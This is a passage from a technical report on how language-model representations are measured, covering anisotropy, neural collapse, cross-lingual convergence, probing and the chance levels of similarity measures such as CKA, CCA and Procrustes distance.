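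Real models can come close to the example, where each text's own part is a third as long as the shared part. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) averaged GPT-2's vectors for each token type and found that the shared mean grew in length from 35 to 379 across the layers, while the typical distance from it fell from about 0.8 to 0.3 of the mean's length. In Gemma-2 this ratio settled at 0.6 to 0.7, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.7 between unrelated token types. *Lost in State Space* (2026) cites an average cosine of around 0.99 for BERT's averaged vectors.

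A rise in cosine similarity across layers is weak evidence that a model has learned to treat inputs alike. *Dispersion Loss Counteracts Embedding Condensation and Improves Generalization in Small Language Models* reports that vectors gradually collapse into a narrow cone as they pass through the layers, especially in smaller models, and that this happens even before training. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models*, found that models with a larger average cosine distance between vectors tend to predict text better, but this correlation doesn't identify which differences the better models preserve.

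Anisotropy also differs from low effective dimension. Adding the same vector to every input's representation can raise the cosines between them to nearly 1 without changing the covariance matrix. Isotropy concerns how evenly the variance is spread over directions, and *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) cites this kind of objection to measuring it with cosines.

### Within-group variance and neighbour purity

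If the inputs have labels, the variance of their representations splits exactly into a part within groups and a part between them. Suppose two texts about sport lie at 1 and 3 on one coordinate, and two about law lie at 7 and 9. Each text is 1 away from its group's average, so the within-group variance is 1. The group averages, 2 and 8, are each 3 away from the overall average, so the between-group variance is 9. Topic therefore accounts for 90% of the total variance. If this share rises from one layer to the next, texts on the same topic are getting closer together relative to the overall spread.

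Neighbour purity is the average share of an input's k nearest neighbours that have the same label as the input. It is 100% here with k = 1. The chance level depends on how common each label is. If a label covers 90% of the inputs, those inputs would have a purity of about 90% even in a random arrangement.

Variance shares and neighbour purity can disagree. If the sport texts lie at 0, 1, 20 and 21 and the law texts at 10 and 11, both groups average 10.5. The between-group variance is then zero, even though every text's nearest neighbour shares its label. Variance shares work best for compact groups, while neighbour purity can also detect a group made up of several clumps.

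### Neural collapse and next-token prediction

In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho described neural collapse, an extreme form of grouping in image classifiers. When training continues after a classifier labels every training image correctly, the last layer's vectors for each class converge towards their average. Once the overall average is subtracted, these class averages become equally long and equally far apart. With three classes, they form the corners of an equilateral triangle. The output weights line up with the class averages, so the classifier in effect picks the class whose average is nearest.

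A language model is also a classifier, with one class for each possible next token, but Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, explain why it doesn't meet the usual conditions for collapse. They trained models on TinyStories, a set of simple synthetic stories with 29,233 token classes. Only d + 1 points can be equally far apart in d dimensions, and the models' representations had at most 1,024 dimensions, so the classes couldn't all be equally far apart. The classes are also very unequal in size, and language models are usually trained for only a few passes through their data.

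The most basic obstacle to convergence is that different tokens can follow the same context. Over half of the TinyStories sequences begin with "Once upon a time", and a comma follows in only three-quarters of these. The model gives identical contexts identical vectors, so the vector for this opening belongs to the comma's class in some stories and to another token's class in others, and it can't lie at two different class averages.

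Wu and Papyan trained models with 3.4 to 205 million parameters and found that their measure of within-class spread decreased with model size and longer training. Models with lower scores also had lower validation loss. But the measure divides the spread by the fourth power of the distance between class averages, rather than the square, so it depends on the scale of the vectors. Making every vector ten times longer would make the score a hundred times smaller without changing how the vectors are arranged. Wu and Papyan also found that class averages got longer with width and training, so some of the decrease may come from this added length. Abrahao reports that a measure of this type produced a false scaling trend in the earlier version of *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*.

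To hold size constant, Wu and Papyan compared 21 small models that differed only in the order of their training data. Within-class spread explained 19% of the differences in validation loss (p = 0.0485), which is weak evidence given that they tested seven properties. The rate at which a model's predictions matched the nearest class average explained 49% (p = 0.0001). All the models had two layers and trained for one epoch, so the result may not apply to larger ones.

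### How much variance goes with the next token

Abrahao measured unit-free variance shares in 14 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each row of data was the vector of one context in Wikipedia text, taken from the second-to-last layer and labeled with the token that came next. A clustering algorithm grouped the tokens into ten categories by their average vectors. This splits the variance into differences between contexts with the same next token, between tokens in the same category, and between categories.

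| Model | Contexts with the same next token | Tokens within a category | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 91% | 5% | 4% |
| GPT-2 XL | 69% | 4% | 28% |
| Pythia-70M | 83% | 9% | 9% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89% | 5% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 85% | 8% | 7% |

In every model except GPT-2 XL, whose token averages lie almost on one line, differences among contexts with the same next token accounted for 79–91% of the variance, and differences between categories accounted for 4–12%. These shares did not change consistently with model size, and they stayed similar when the number of token types rose from about 500 to about 25,000. Under complete neural collapse, contexts with the same next token would account for none of the variance, so these models are very far from it.

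The category share needs a control because clustering finds groups in any set of points. The model's clusters were only 1.1 to 1.75 times as separated as clusters of random points with the same covariance but no linguistic structure. Two other results are better evidence that the categories are real. Untrained models had about a tenth as much category structure, and using parts of speech instead of clusters gave similar results.

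Category structure also appeared early and then partly weakened. In Pythia, its share of the variance peaked at 15–21% within the first thousand training steps, fell to about 6%, and later grew by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 in four of the six model sizes. In OLMo-2, the share fell from 20% after about a billion tokens to 8% after 21 billion, then rose to 11% by the end of the main training stage. Anyone repeating this should check that the checkpoints differ, because Abrahao's software had silently loaded the final Pythia-2.8B model eight times, which produced a perfectly flat curve.

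### Why the spread within a category can't vanish

Abrahao argues that a model needs some of the remaining within-class spread to make predictions, whereas many researchers regard the spread as incomplete collapse that more training would finish. For example, in a category with two tokens, "he" and "she", the model chooses between them using a score, the inner product of the context's vector with the difference between the two tokens' output weights. If every context in the category had the same vector, the score would always be the same, so the context couldn't influence the choice.

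The proof turns this into a minimum amount of spread:

D ≥ 16 q(1 − q) I / R²

Here D is the average squared distance of the contexts' vectors from their mean, q is the average probability of "he", I is the information that the context provides about the choice, and R is the greatest length allowed for the difference in output weights. The argument has three steps:

- To provide information I, the context has to change the probability of "he", whose variance must be at least q(1 − q)I.
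- The curve that converts scores to probabilities has a slope of at most 1/4, so the variance of the score is at least 16 times that of the probability.
- Output weights of length R can't produce a score variance greater than R²D.

If q = 0.5, R = 2 and I = 0.35 nats, which is about half the maximum I for two options, then D must be at least 0.35. Doubling R lowers this minimum to about 0.09. The result therefore rules out complete collapse but allows a model with long output weights to come close to it. It has been proved only for categories of two tokens, and the general version is a conjecture.

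The minimum doesn't explain why the spread is as large as 79–91%. In 286 token pairs from four models, the median variance of the score was 21 times its minimum. The total spread within a category also had no consistent relationship with how much the category's choices depended on context. That dependence did correlate with the distance between the category's token averages, with rank correlations of 0.58 to 0.85 when there were more than ten categories. Much of the remaining spread may have simpler causes. For example, contexts that precede "the" end in many different words, and the residual stream can still contain information about those words.

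### Grouping by subject and by answer

The grouping also depends on how a model learns a task. In *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2024), Doimo, Serra and colleagues compared few-shot prompting, which puts solved examples before the question, with fine-tuning, which changes the weights. They used 9,181 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects and kept the vector of each prompt's last token. Their clustering method finds dense regions of points and merges two regions if the dip in density between them could be due to chance. They compared the clusters with the labels using the adjusted Rand index, which is about 0 for a chance match and 1 for a perfect one.

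| Model | Subject, early layers, five examples | Answer, late layers, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.82 | about 0.25 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.72 | about 0.45 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.63 | about 0.2 |

Without examples, the index for subject stayed below 0.27. With five examples, more than 80% of the members came from a single subject in 75 of the 77 clusters in layer 4 of Llama 3 8B, and related subjects such as medicine and biology had neighbouring clusters. Fine-tuning mainly changed the second half of the network, where it grouped questions by the letter of the answer. Few-shot prompting hardly did this in the two smaller models, where the index for answer letter was below 0.05, but in Llama 3 70B that index reached 0.35 to 0.40. Prompting and fine-tuning can therefore produce similar accuracy with different internal groupings, and the difference may shrink in more capable models.

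The early layers may have grouped prompts by subject only because prompts on the same subject shared text. The examples came from a set with only five per subject, so two five-example prompts on the same subject probably contained the same examples in a different order. Giving each question different examples from its subject would help to test this.

### Translations and paraphrases in the middle layers

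Representations of sentences with the same meaning become more alike in the middle of a network. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, ran about 2,000 English sentences and a paraphrase of each through DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model. They found each sentence's nearest neighbour among the originals and checked how closely the paraphrases of those two sentences ranked as neighbours, then repeated this starting from the paraphrases. The score is 0 for random pairing and 1 if the nearest neighbours always match. It was low in the early layers, high in the central ones, and fell clearly only in the last layer. Translations gave similar results. The score is fairly lenient, since with 2,000 sentences it reaches 0.9 even if the matching neighbour ranks only 100th on average.

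Tezuka and Inoue (2025), in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, found the same rise and fall between English and four other languages in Llama 3 8B, using neighbour overlap. Japanese and Korean sentences remained partly separate from English even in the middle layers. Setting to zero 1,000 neurons (0.2% of the total) that moved vectors towards the region shared by the languages sharply reduced the difference in similarity between translated and unrelated sentence pairs. Doing the same to 1,000 random neurons had almost no effect.

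Other evidence seems to contradict the idea of a shared region. In *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, Martins and Dunn (2026) averaged the token vectors of 400,000 parallel sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and French in Llama 3.2 1B. In the first, middle and last layers, 98–99% of the sentences were closest to the average of their own language. They conclude that language dominates content in every layer.

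Both results can be true of the same layer. Suppose three English sentences lie at 0, 1 and 5 on a line and their Spanish translations lie at 100, 101 and 105. Each sentence's neighbours in its own language are translations of its counterpart's neighbours, so measures like those of Acevedo and Tezuka give the highest score. But every sentence is far closer to the others in its language than to its translation. The neighbour measures show that two languages arrange meanings in the same way, which doesn't require translations to lie in the same place.

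Sentences' representations can be closest to their own language's average even when language accounts for little of the variance. Suppose a layer has 2,048 coordinates, each with a variance of 1 within a language, and the averages of two languages are 5 apart. About 99% of sentences are then closest to their own language's average, although language accounts for only 0.3% of the variance. Reporting the share of variance that language accounts for would show whether it dominates.

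Word overlap is another confound, because paraphrases often share many words. Pairs such as "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog" make a good control because they have the same words but different meanings. *Representation Interventions Enable Lifelong Knowledge Memory Control in LLMs* (2025) found that paraphrases stayed closer together than unrelated queries with similar wording. However, *Computation Over Geometry* (2026) used sentence pairs with matched word overlap and found that vectors computed separately for each sentence poorly predicted whether the two had the same meaning, while a model that read both sentences together did better. Closeness in the middle layers may therefore reflect broad topic more than exact meaning.

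### Checking whether the model has lost the distinction

When the vectors for translations of a sentence become more similar, the model may have discarded information about the input language, or it may have kept that information in directions with little variance. To find out which, researchers train a probe, a small classifier, to predict the language from the vectors and test it on new inputs. If the probe succeeds, the model has grouped the translations without losing information about their language.

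The probe has to be trained on the layer or modified activations being studied. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) removed the directions most associated with language from models' activations, then used probes to identify which of eleven languages a maths problem was in. A probe trained before the removal often failed, but a newly trained one was right more than 99.7% of the time. The old probe's failure showed only that it could no longer detect the information, which was still present. The test also kept all translations of a problem together, so no problem appeared in both the training and the test data.

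Results on identifying an input's language from its representations differ between models. Martins and Dunn could identify the language throughout Llama 3.2 1B in a test with over 200 languages, and *CLaS-Bench* (2026) reports over 99% accuracy from layer 14 onwards in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. But *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) found that language became harder to identify in the middle layers of BLOOM-560M as training went on. The choice of rows may explain some of this disagreement, since averaging over a whole sentence combines clues from all its tokens.

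Information can still be present when a linear probe fails to decode it. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found that token identity was hardest to decode around the middle of the network and became easier to decode in later layers. The middle layers must have kept that information, either in a form that a linear probe can't decode or in the vectors of other tokens. Using a nonlinear probe and including other token positions would help locate it.

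A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the distinction. Showing that requires removing the information so thoroughly that a retrained probe fails, then comparing the model's outputs with and without that information.

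## Measuring similarity between two models

When two models process the same texts, the rows of their activation matrices correspond but the columns do not, so subtracting one matrix from the other would be meaningless. Every similarity score must ignore some differences between the matrices, and two scores that ignore different ones can give completely different results for the same pair of models.

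### Which differences to ignore

The least controversial difference to ignore is the order of the coordinates. Rotations and reflections include reorderings and preserve every distance and angle between the inputs' vectors. Uniform scaling multiplies all of a model's vectors by the same number. Invertible linear maps include all of these changes and can also stretch some directions and shrink others, as long as they don't shrink any to zero.

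The argument for ignoring all invertible linear maps is that the next layer can undo one with a matching change to its weights, leaving the network's output the same. Kornblith and colleagues object that gradient descent learns fastest along directions of high variance, so stretching a direction changes how a network trains. They add that networks trained from different seeds have similar large principal directions, and a measure that ignores stretching misses this similarity.

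With 1,000 texts and a width of 4,096, some invertible linear map can move the texts' vectors to almost any other 1,000 positions. A similarity measure that is unaffected by all such maps therefore gives almost any two models the same score, as the theorem about wide layers described earlier implies.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) goes further and defines two representations as similar if they contain the same information about the input. Two models can easily meet this definition even if they arrange texts in unrelated ways. If each model gives every text its own vector, the vector identifies the text, so both representations contain all the information about it. Kornblith and colleagues reject mutual information, a related measure, for a similar reason.

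### Canonical correlation and SVCCA

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds one direction in each model such that the inputs' positions along the two directions correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds the next most correlated pair of directions, requiring positions along them to be uncorrelated with positions along the earlier ones. It repeats this step until there are as many pairs as the narrower model has dimensions. Researchers then average the correlations, often after squaring them.

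CCA gives the same score if either model's activations are transformed by an invertible linear map. In effect, it rescales every direction to the same variance, so a direction with almost no variance counts as much as the one with the most. SVCCA drops the lowest-variance principal directions before running CCA, but the directions it keeps still count equally. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) gives more weight to the correlations that account for more of one model's activations. CCA is a reasonable choice for testing whether two models contain the same linear information, even if that information has little variance, as long as there are far more inputs than coordinates.

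### Linear and kernel CKA

Linear CKA compares the models' Gram matrices in three steps:

- Centre each activation matrix and compute its Gram matrix.
- Multiply the two Gram matrices entry by entry and add up the products.
- Divide by the square root of the same sum for the first matrix with itself times that for the second with itself.

If X and Y are the centred activation matrices, this equals

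CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA ignores rotations, uniform scaling and any offset that all inputs share.

CKA compares every principal direction of one model with every principal direction of the other and weights each comparison by the product of their variances, so the largest directions dominate the score. In image classifiers that differed only in their seed, Kornblith and colleagues found that the last pooled layer had 64 coordinates but a shared subspace of only about 10 dimensions, the number of image classes. CKA suits comparisons of the overall arrangement of inputs, especially between layers of different widths. A few extreme inputs can also raise or lower the score.

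Kernel CKA replaces the inner products with another measure of closeness. The usual choice is the RBF kernel, exp(−distance²/2σ²), with σ set to a fraction of the median distance between inputs. If σ is half the median, the closeness of two inputs is 0.98 at a tenth of the median distance, 0.14 at the median distance, and almost 0 at twice the median distance. A smaller σ makes the score depend more on nearby inputs.

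### Procrustes distance

The Procrustes distance measures how closely one set of vectors can be rotated onto another. The researcher centres both activation matrices, scales each so that its squared entries add up to 1, and finds the rotation or reflection that brings them closest together. The sum of the remaining squared differences is

2 − 2 × (sum of the singular values of XᵀY),

which ranges from 0 for a perfect fit to 2. If one model is narrower, adding columns of zeros makes the widths equal. Like CKA, this distance ignores rotations, scaling and offsets, but it gives more weight to medium-sized directions.

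To illustrate the difference, suppose model 1 has two principal directions, with variances of 4 and 1, and the inputs vary in a different pattern along each. The table compares model 1 with three versions of model 2. "Procrustes similarity" here is 1 minus half the squared distance.

| Model 2 | Mean squared CCA | Linear CKA | Procrustes similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares only the large pattern | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
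| Shares only the small pattern | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Shares both, with equal variances | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

In the first two rows, model 2 also has variances of 4 and 1, but one of its patterns is unrelated to either pattern in model 1. CCA can't distinguish the two rows. In the first row, CKA is close to 1 even though half of the patterns don't match. This is because CKA multiplies variances, giving (4 × 4)/(4² + 1²) = 16/17, while Procrustes multiplies standard deviations, giving (2 × 2)/(4 + 1) = 4/5. Procrustes is a good choice when smaller directions might matter but the smallest ones are probably noise.

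### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), the neuroscience method described earlier, scores the similarity of two models by correlating their tables of differences between inputs. For 1,000 inputs, each table covers 499,500 pairs. The correlation is usually a rank correlation, which uses only the order of the differences.

RSA ignores different transformations depending on how the researcher measures the differences between inputs. With ordinary distances, it ignores rotations and uniform scaling. With 1 minus the correlation of two vectors, it ignores the length of each vector, but a rotation can change the result because the correlation subtracts the average of each vector's coordinates. Using a rank correlation to compare the two models' sets of differences also makes RSA ignore any change that preserves the order of those differences. RSA mainly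 reflects the coarse arrangement of inputs, because every pair counts equally and most pairs are not close neighbours. It is useful for comparisons with brain recordings, or when the order of distances is comparable but their sizes are not.

### Neighbour overlap

Neighbour overlap is the average share of an input's k nearest neighbours that two models have in common. Some researchers instead report the Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of shared neighbours by the number that appear in either model's list. If two models share 5 of 10 neighbours, the overlap is 5/10 = 0.5 but the Jaccard similarity is 5/15 ≈ 0.33.

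The overlap depends only on which inputs are closest. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plato to Aristotle* that a nonlinear change to all distances can lower CKA without changing any neighbour set. Suppose one model places four inputs at 0, 1, 3 and 7 on a line, and another places them at 0, 1, 10 and 100. In both models, the first two inputs are each other's nearest neighbours, the third input's nearest neighbour is the second, and the fourth's is the third, so the overlap at k = 1 is 1.

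To calculate CKA, the researcher centres both sets of positions:

| Input | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | −2.75 | −27.75 |
| B | −1.75 | −26.75 |
| C | 0.25 | −17.75 |
| D | 4.25 | 72.25 |

The products of the two columns add up to 425.75, and the squares add up to 28.75 and 7,020.75. With one coordinate per model, CKA is 425.75²/(28.75 × 7,020.75), or about 0.90. Input D accounts for 74% of the second model's sum of squares. RSA with ordinary distances gives 1 if it uses a rank correlation, because the six distances have the same order in both models, and about 0.91 otherwise, because their relative sizes differ.

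CKA can also be high when the two models' nearest neighbours don't overlap. Suppose one model maps six inputs to 0, 1, 3, 100, 101 and 103, and another maps them, in the same order, to 0, 3, 1, 100, 103 and 101. CKA is 0.999 because both models have the same two distant groups. But every input has a different nearest neighbour in the second model, so the overlap at k = 1 is 0. Shi and colleagues prove that identical distances imply identical neighbours, but this example shows that nearly identical Gram matrices don't guarantee the same neighbours.

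The number of inputs also changes what the overlap measures. Ten neighbours are the closest 1% of 1,000 inputs but the closest 0.01% of 100,000. With the same k, a larger set tests agreement at shorter distances, where small differences between models are more likely to replace one neighbour with another. Scores from sets of different sizes are easier to compare if k is the same fraction of the inputs. Neighbour overlap suits search and other uses that depend on close matches.

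### Matching layers across seeds

Kornblith and colleagues tested several measures on pairs of networks with the same architecture but different seeds. For each layer of one network, they found the most similar layer in the other and counted how often it was the corresponding layer. They did this for ten image classifiers and for the encoders of ten transformers trained to translate English into German. The table shows the percentage of correct matches. The linear regression measure is the share of one layer's variance that a linear map from the other layer can predict.

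| Measure | Image classifiers | Transformers, attention or feed-forward output | Transformers, residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4 | 94.9 | 90.9 |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6 | 95.3 | 95.2 |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9 | 89.5 | 75.9 |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1 | 90.8 | 84.7 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 | 96.1 | 87.0 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 76.0 | 36.9 |
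| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 86.0 | 73.6 |
| RBF CKA, σ = 0.4 × median | 99.1 | 89.1 | 98.1 |

Guessing would be right about 11% of the time for the nine image-classifier layers and 8% for the twelve transformer sublayers. On image classifiers, linear CKA was almost perfect, while the CCA measures were at best slightly better than guessing. This result helped make CKA popular, but it doesn't carry over to transformers, where CCA matched more layers than linear CKA at both points in the table. Part of the reason may be that the transformer test used 75,804 tokens, far more than the width of a layer.

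The test also rewards measures for ignoring differences between seeds. That is appropriate only if those differences don't affect what the networks do.

### Do the measures detect changes that affect behaviour?

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, first compared PWCCA, linear CKA and Procrustes on pairs of 12-layer BERT models that differed only in their pretraining seed. Under PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of the other than from any other layer of its own network. CKA could distinguish the other model's layer 7 from layers three steps away, and Procrustes could distinguish it from layers four or five steps away.

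Deleting the smallest principal directions from BERT's last layer reversed the results. A deletion counted as detected once the distance from the original exceeded the usual distance between two models trained from different seeds. The damage was measured by training a linear probe to classify the sentiment of film reviews, where guessing gives 50% accuracy.

| Measure | Directions deleted before detection | Probe accuracy at that point (80% before deletion) |
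|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA therefore missed changes that removed more than half of the probe's advantage over guessing. This failure and PWCCA's failure on seeds have a common cause. Small directions contain much of the random variation between seeds but also information that a probe can use, so giving them more weight makes a measure more sensitive to both.

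Ding and colleagues then replaced these informal tests with a more general one. They took the best-performing representation in a collection as the reference, and compared every other representation's distance from it with the difference in performance between the two. The table shows the rank correlations, which are higher when distance matches behaviour more closely.

| What varied, and the behaviour measured | Procrustes | Linear CKA | PWCCA |
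|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer, sentiment probe | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Seed and deleted directions, sentiment probe | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed, misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds, antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds, numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

In the third row, BERT models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed had similar accuracy on ordinary sentence pairs, but their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60% on pairs where shared words suggest the wrong answer. All three measures partly predicted these differences from activations on ordinary sentences, and PWCCA did so best. Some of PWCCA's sensitivity in the seed test was therefore a response to real differences in behaviour. None of the measures did well on the tests in the last two rows. The averages across the language tests were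 close, at 0.58 for Procrustes, 0.56 for CKA and 0.54 for PWCCA.

### The ReSi benchmark

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is a much larger comparison, covering 24 measures and six tests on language, image and graph models. The language models were BERT, its variant ALBERT and SmolLM2, a newer model with 1.7 billion parameters, all fine-tuned to classify text. Two tests compare similarity with differences in models' accuracy or in their individual predictions. Three check whether models trained in the same way are more similar to each other than to models trained differently. The last checks whether similarity falls as layers get further apart.

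Linear CKA had the best overall rank on language models, but it came eighth on image models and eleventh on graph models. Even within language, it did not win every test. These are the results for BERT on film-review sentiment, using the token vector that the classifier reads:

| Test | Linear CKA | Procrustes | RSA | PWCCA | Jaccard, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in accuracy | −0.06 | −0.14 | −0.23 | −0.33 | 0.17 |
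| Difference in predictions | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.44 | −0.32 | 0.54 |
| Random training labels | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Shortcuts in the training data | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Altered training text | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Distance between layers | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

The first two rows and the last are rank correlations. The other three rows measure how well similarity separates pairs of models trained the same way from mixed pairs, where 1 is perfect separation. Random scores would give about 0.29 for the labels and shortcuts and 0.44 for the altered text, since those are the shares of pairs trained the same way. CKA was barely better than chance at detecting which BERT models had learned to rely on a shortcut, a special token that gave away the label. Jaccard similarity did much better on shortcuts but was no better than chance on altered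 text.

Preprocessing can matter as much as the choice of measure. In the test with random labels, Procrustes scored 0.49 when Klabunde and colleagues scaled each activation matrix to the same overall size, and 0.86 when they did not. The activations evidently differed in size between BERT models that learned the true labels and those that memorised random ones.

For language models, Klabunde and colleagues recommend linear CKA, which compares tables of inner products, or distance correlation, which compares tables of distances. Either is a sensible default for the last layer of a fine-tuned classifier, where they ran all their tests except the one on layer distance. Their results are weaker evidence for using these measures on the middle layers of a large model without such fine-tuning.

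### Why no measure wins every test

A similarity measure is better at matching layers across seeds if it is insensitive to the effects of the seed, but better at predicting errors on misleading sentences if it detects those effects. No fixed weighting of directions can be best at both tests. Some changes to training also affect the largest directions, while others mainly affect which inputs are close neighbours, and a single number can't give full weight to both.

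The "correct" answers in these tests are also assumptions. Klabunde and colleagues acknowledge that two models with identical behaviour could work differently inside. A low similarity score would then be right, but the test would count it as an error. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) cites an example in which recurrent networks with different architectures performed the same task with similar dynamics but different geometry.

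CKA's weighting towards large directions is a particular concern for language models. Li, Agrawal and colleagues found that removing the ten largest principal directions from the final layer barely changed accuracy on science questions. Those directions can largely determine CKA, so a high score might be weak evidence that two models are similar in the directions needed for that task. Reporting CKA alongside Procrustes and neighbour overlap shows whether a conclusion depends on the weighting.

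### What a score implies about decodable information

Harvey and colleagues worked out what similarity scores imply about what linear probes can decode from two models. They choose a target, which is one number for each input, and fit the best linear readout of it from each model. They then measure how well the two readouts agree, and average this agreement over random targets whose values are uncorrelated between inputs. A high similarity score does not guarantee that a linear probe can decode from one model everything it can decode from the other.

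The normalised average is exactly linear CKA if the penalty is on the size of the readout's weights, and the mean squared canonical correlation if the penalty is on the size of its output. This explains why the two scores respond so differently to low-variance directions. A readout needs large weights to amplify the weak signal in these directions, which the first penalty discourages but the second does not.

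A CKA of 0.94 is therefore an average over random targets, and the agreement on any particular target can be much lower. In the earlier example where the two models share only the large pattern, a target that follows model 1's small pattern can be decoded perfectly from model 1 but not at all from model 2. Real targets, such as whether a sentence is true, aren't random either. A researcher interested in a few targets can calculate the agreement on those directly, a possibility that Harvey and colleagues also raise.

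They also prove that a small Procrustes distance implies a small average difference between the readouts, if both use the same normalisation. A small average difference implies a small Procrustes distance only if the difference between the two normalised Gram matrices lies along a few directions. For example, suppose that two models have no pattern in common, that each spreads its variance equally over 50 directions, and that the eigenvalues of each Gram matrix add up to 1. The squared Procrustes distance is then 2, the maximum, but the average squared difference between the readouts is only 1/50 + 1/50 = 0.04. This difference is small because both readouts are weak. CKA, which corrects for their strength, is 0.

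## Setting the chance level of a similarity score, and the part dimension plays

Two unrelated representations rarely have a similarity score of zero. Pairing each text's vector in one model with a random text's vector in another removes any real correspondence, but CKA can still be 0.4. This chance level depends on how many directions the representations use, so interpreting a similarity score often requires measuring their dimension.

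### Chance levels of CKA and neighbour overlap

Shi and colleagues prove that with randomly paired inputs, the expected linear CKA is

chance CKA = √(PR₁ × PR₂) / (n − 1),

where PR₁ and PR₂ are the participation ratios of the two representations and n is the number of inputs. The numerator is the geometric mean of the two ratios.

We can check the formula by hand on the four-input layer from the start of this report. Its eigenvalues are 4 and 1, so its participation ratio is 25/17, or about 1.47, and the formula gives a chance level of 1.47/3 = 0.49 for comparing the layer with itself. There are 24 ways to pair the four inputs. Four of them give a CKA of 1, four give 0.47, and sixteen give 0.37, so the average is 0.49, which matches the formula.

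The chance level is above zero because of the self-pairs on the Gram matrix's diagonal, which also bias the participation ratio. These entries are never negative, and shuffling the inputs only reorders them along the diagonal, so the two diagonals always overlap. When the variance is spread over many directions, different inputs have small inner products and the diagonal makes up more of the matrix.

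Neighbour overlap has a simpler chance level. Under random pairing, each of an input's k nearest neighbours in the first model has a k/(n − 1) chance of being among its k nearest neighbours in the second, where n is the number of inputs. The expected overlap is therefore k/(n − 1), whatever the width or dimension. The table compares the two measures for 1,024 inputs.

| Participation ratio of both representations | Chance CKA | Chance neighbour overlap, k = 10 |
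|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 400 | 0.39 | 0.01 |

If one participation ratio is 50 and the other is 400, the chance CKA is 0.14. Neighbour overlap still needs a correction when the number of inputs changes, because its chance level with k = 10 is 0.08 for 123 inputs and 0.001 for 10,000.

The formula uses the sample's participation ratio without the correction by Chun and colleagues. Their approximation of the uncorrected ratio, for vectors of similar length, implies that two representations with the same true ratio D have a chance level of roughly D/(n + D) with n inputs. If D is 400, 1,024 inputs give a sample ratio of only about 290, and so a chance CKA of about 0.28. Lowering the chance level to 0.05 requires about 19 inputs per effective dimension, or 7,600 in this case.

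In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues call this inflation the "width confounder". They derive it for independent coordinates of equal variance, where the effective dimension equals the width. In a trained model the two can differ greatly. A layer 4,096 wide with a participation ratio of 50 has the chance level of a 50-dimensional one. Width can still be a rough guide. Across pairs of vision transformers from the same family, tested on the same 1,024 images, the score needed to exceed chance correlated at 0.88 with the models' combined width.

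Other measures behaved differently in simulations by Gröger and colleagues. RSA stayed near zero for unrelated data, and SVCCA barely changed with width. The average canonical correlation was highest when the width was close to the number of inputs, while PWCCA approached its maximum at that width and stayed near it at larger widths.

### How dimension can look like convergence

Suppose a researcher compares two small models on 1,024 texts and finds a CKA of 0.30, then compares two large models and finds 0.40. If the participation ratios are 50 for the small models and 200 for the large ones, the chance levels are 0.05 and 0.20. The small models' score is then 26% of the way from chance to a perfect score and the large models' is 25%, so the apparent convergence comes entirely from the large models' higher dimension.

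The same problem affects comparisons between layers and between training checkpoints, since the participation ratio can change across both. If fine-tuning spreads the variance over more directions, raw CKA may rise even though the models' representations have not become more similar. Reporting the participation ratios with each CKA score lets readers calculate the chance level.

Dimension also inflates CKA between related models. Gröger and colleagues consider two models whose coordinates are all independent, except that each has a correlation of ρ with its counterpart in the other model. With unlimited inputs, CKA would be ρ². With a fixed number of inputs it approaches 1 as the width grows, even if ρ is small. In this example the measured score is roughly

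c + (1 − c) × ρ²,

where c is the chance level. For ρ = 0.5, the true CKA is 0.25. If the width equals the number of inputs, c is about 0.5 and the measured CKA is about 0.63. Rearranging the formula gives (score − c)/(1 − c), which recovers the true 0.25. Subtracting c alone would give 0.13, which is too low.

### Reporting the best of many layer pairs

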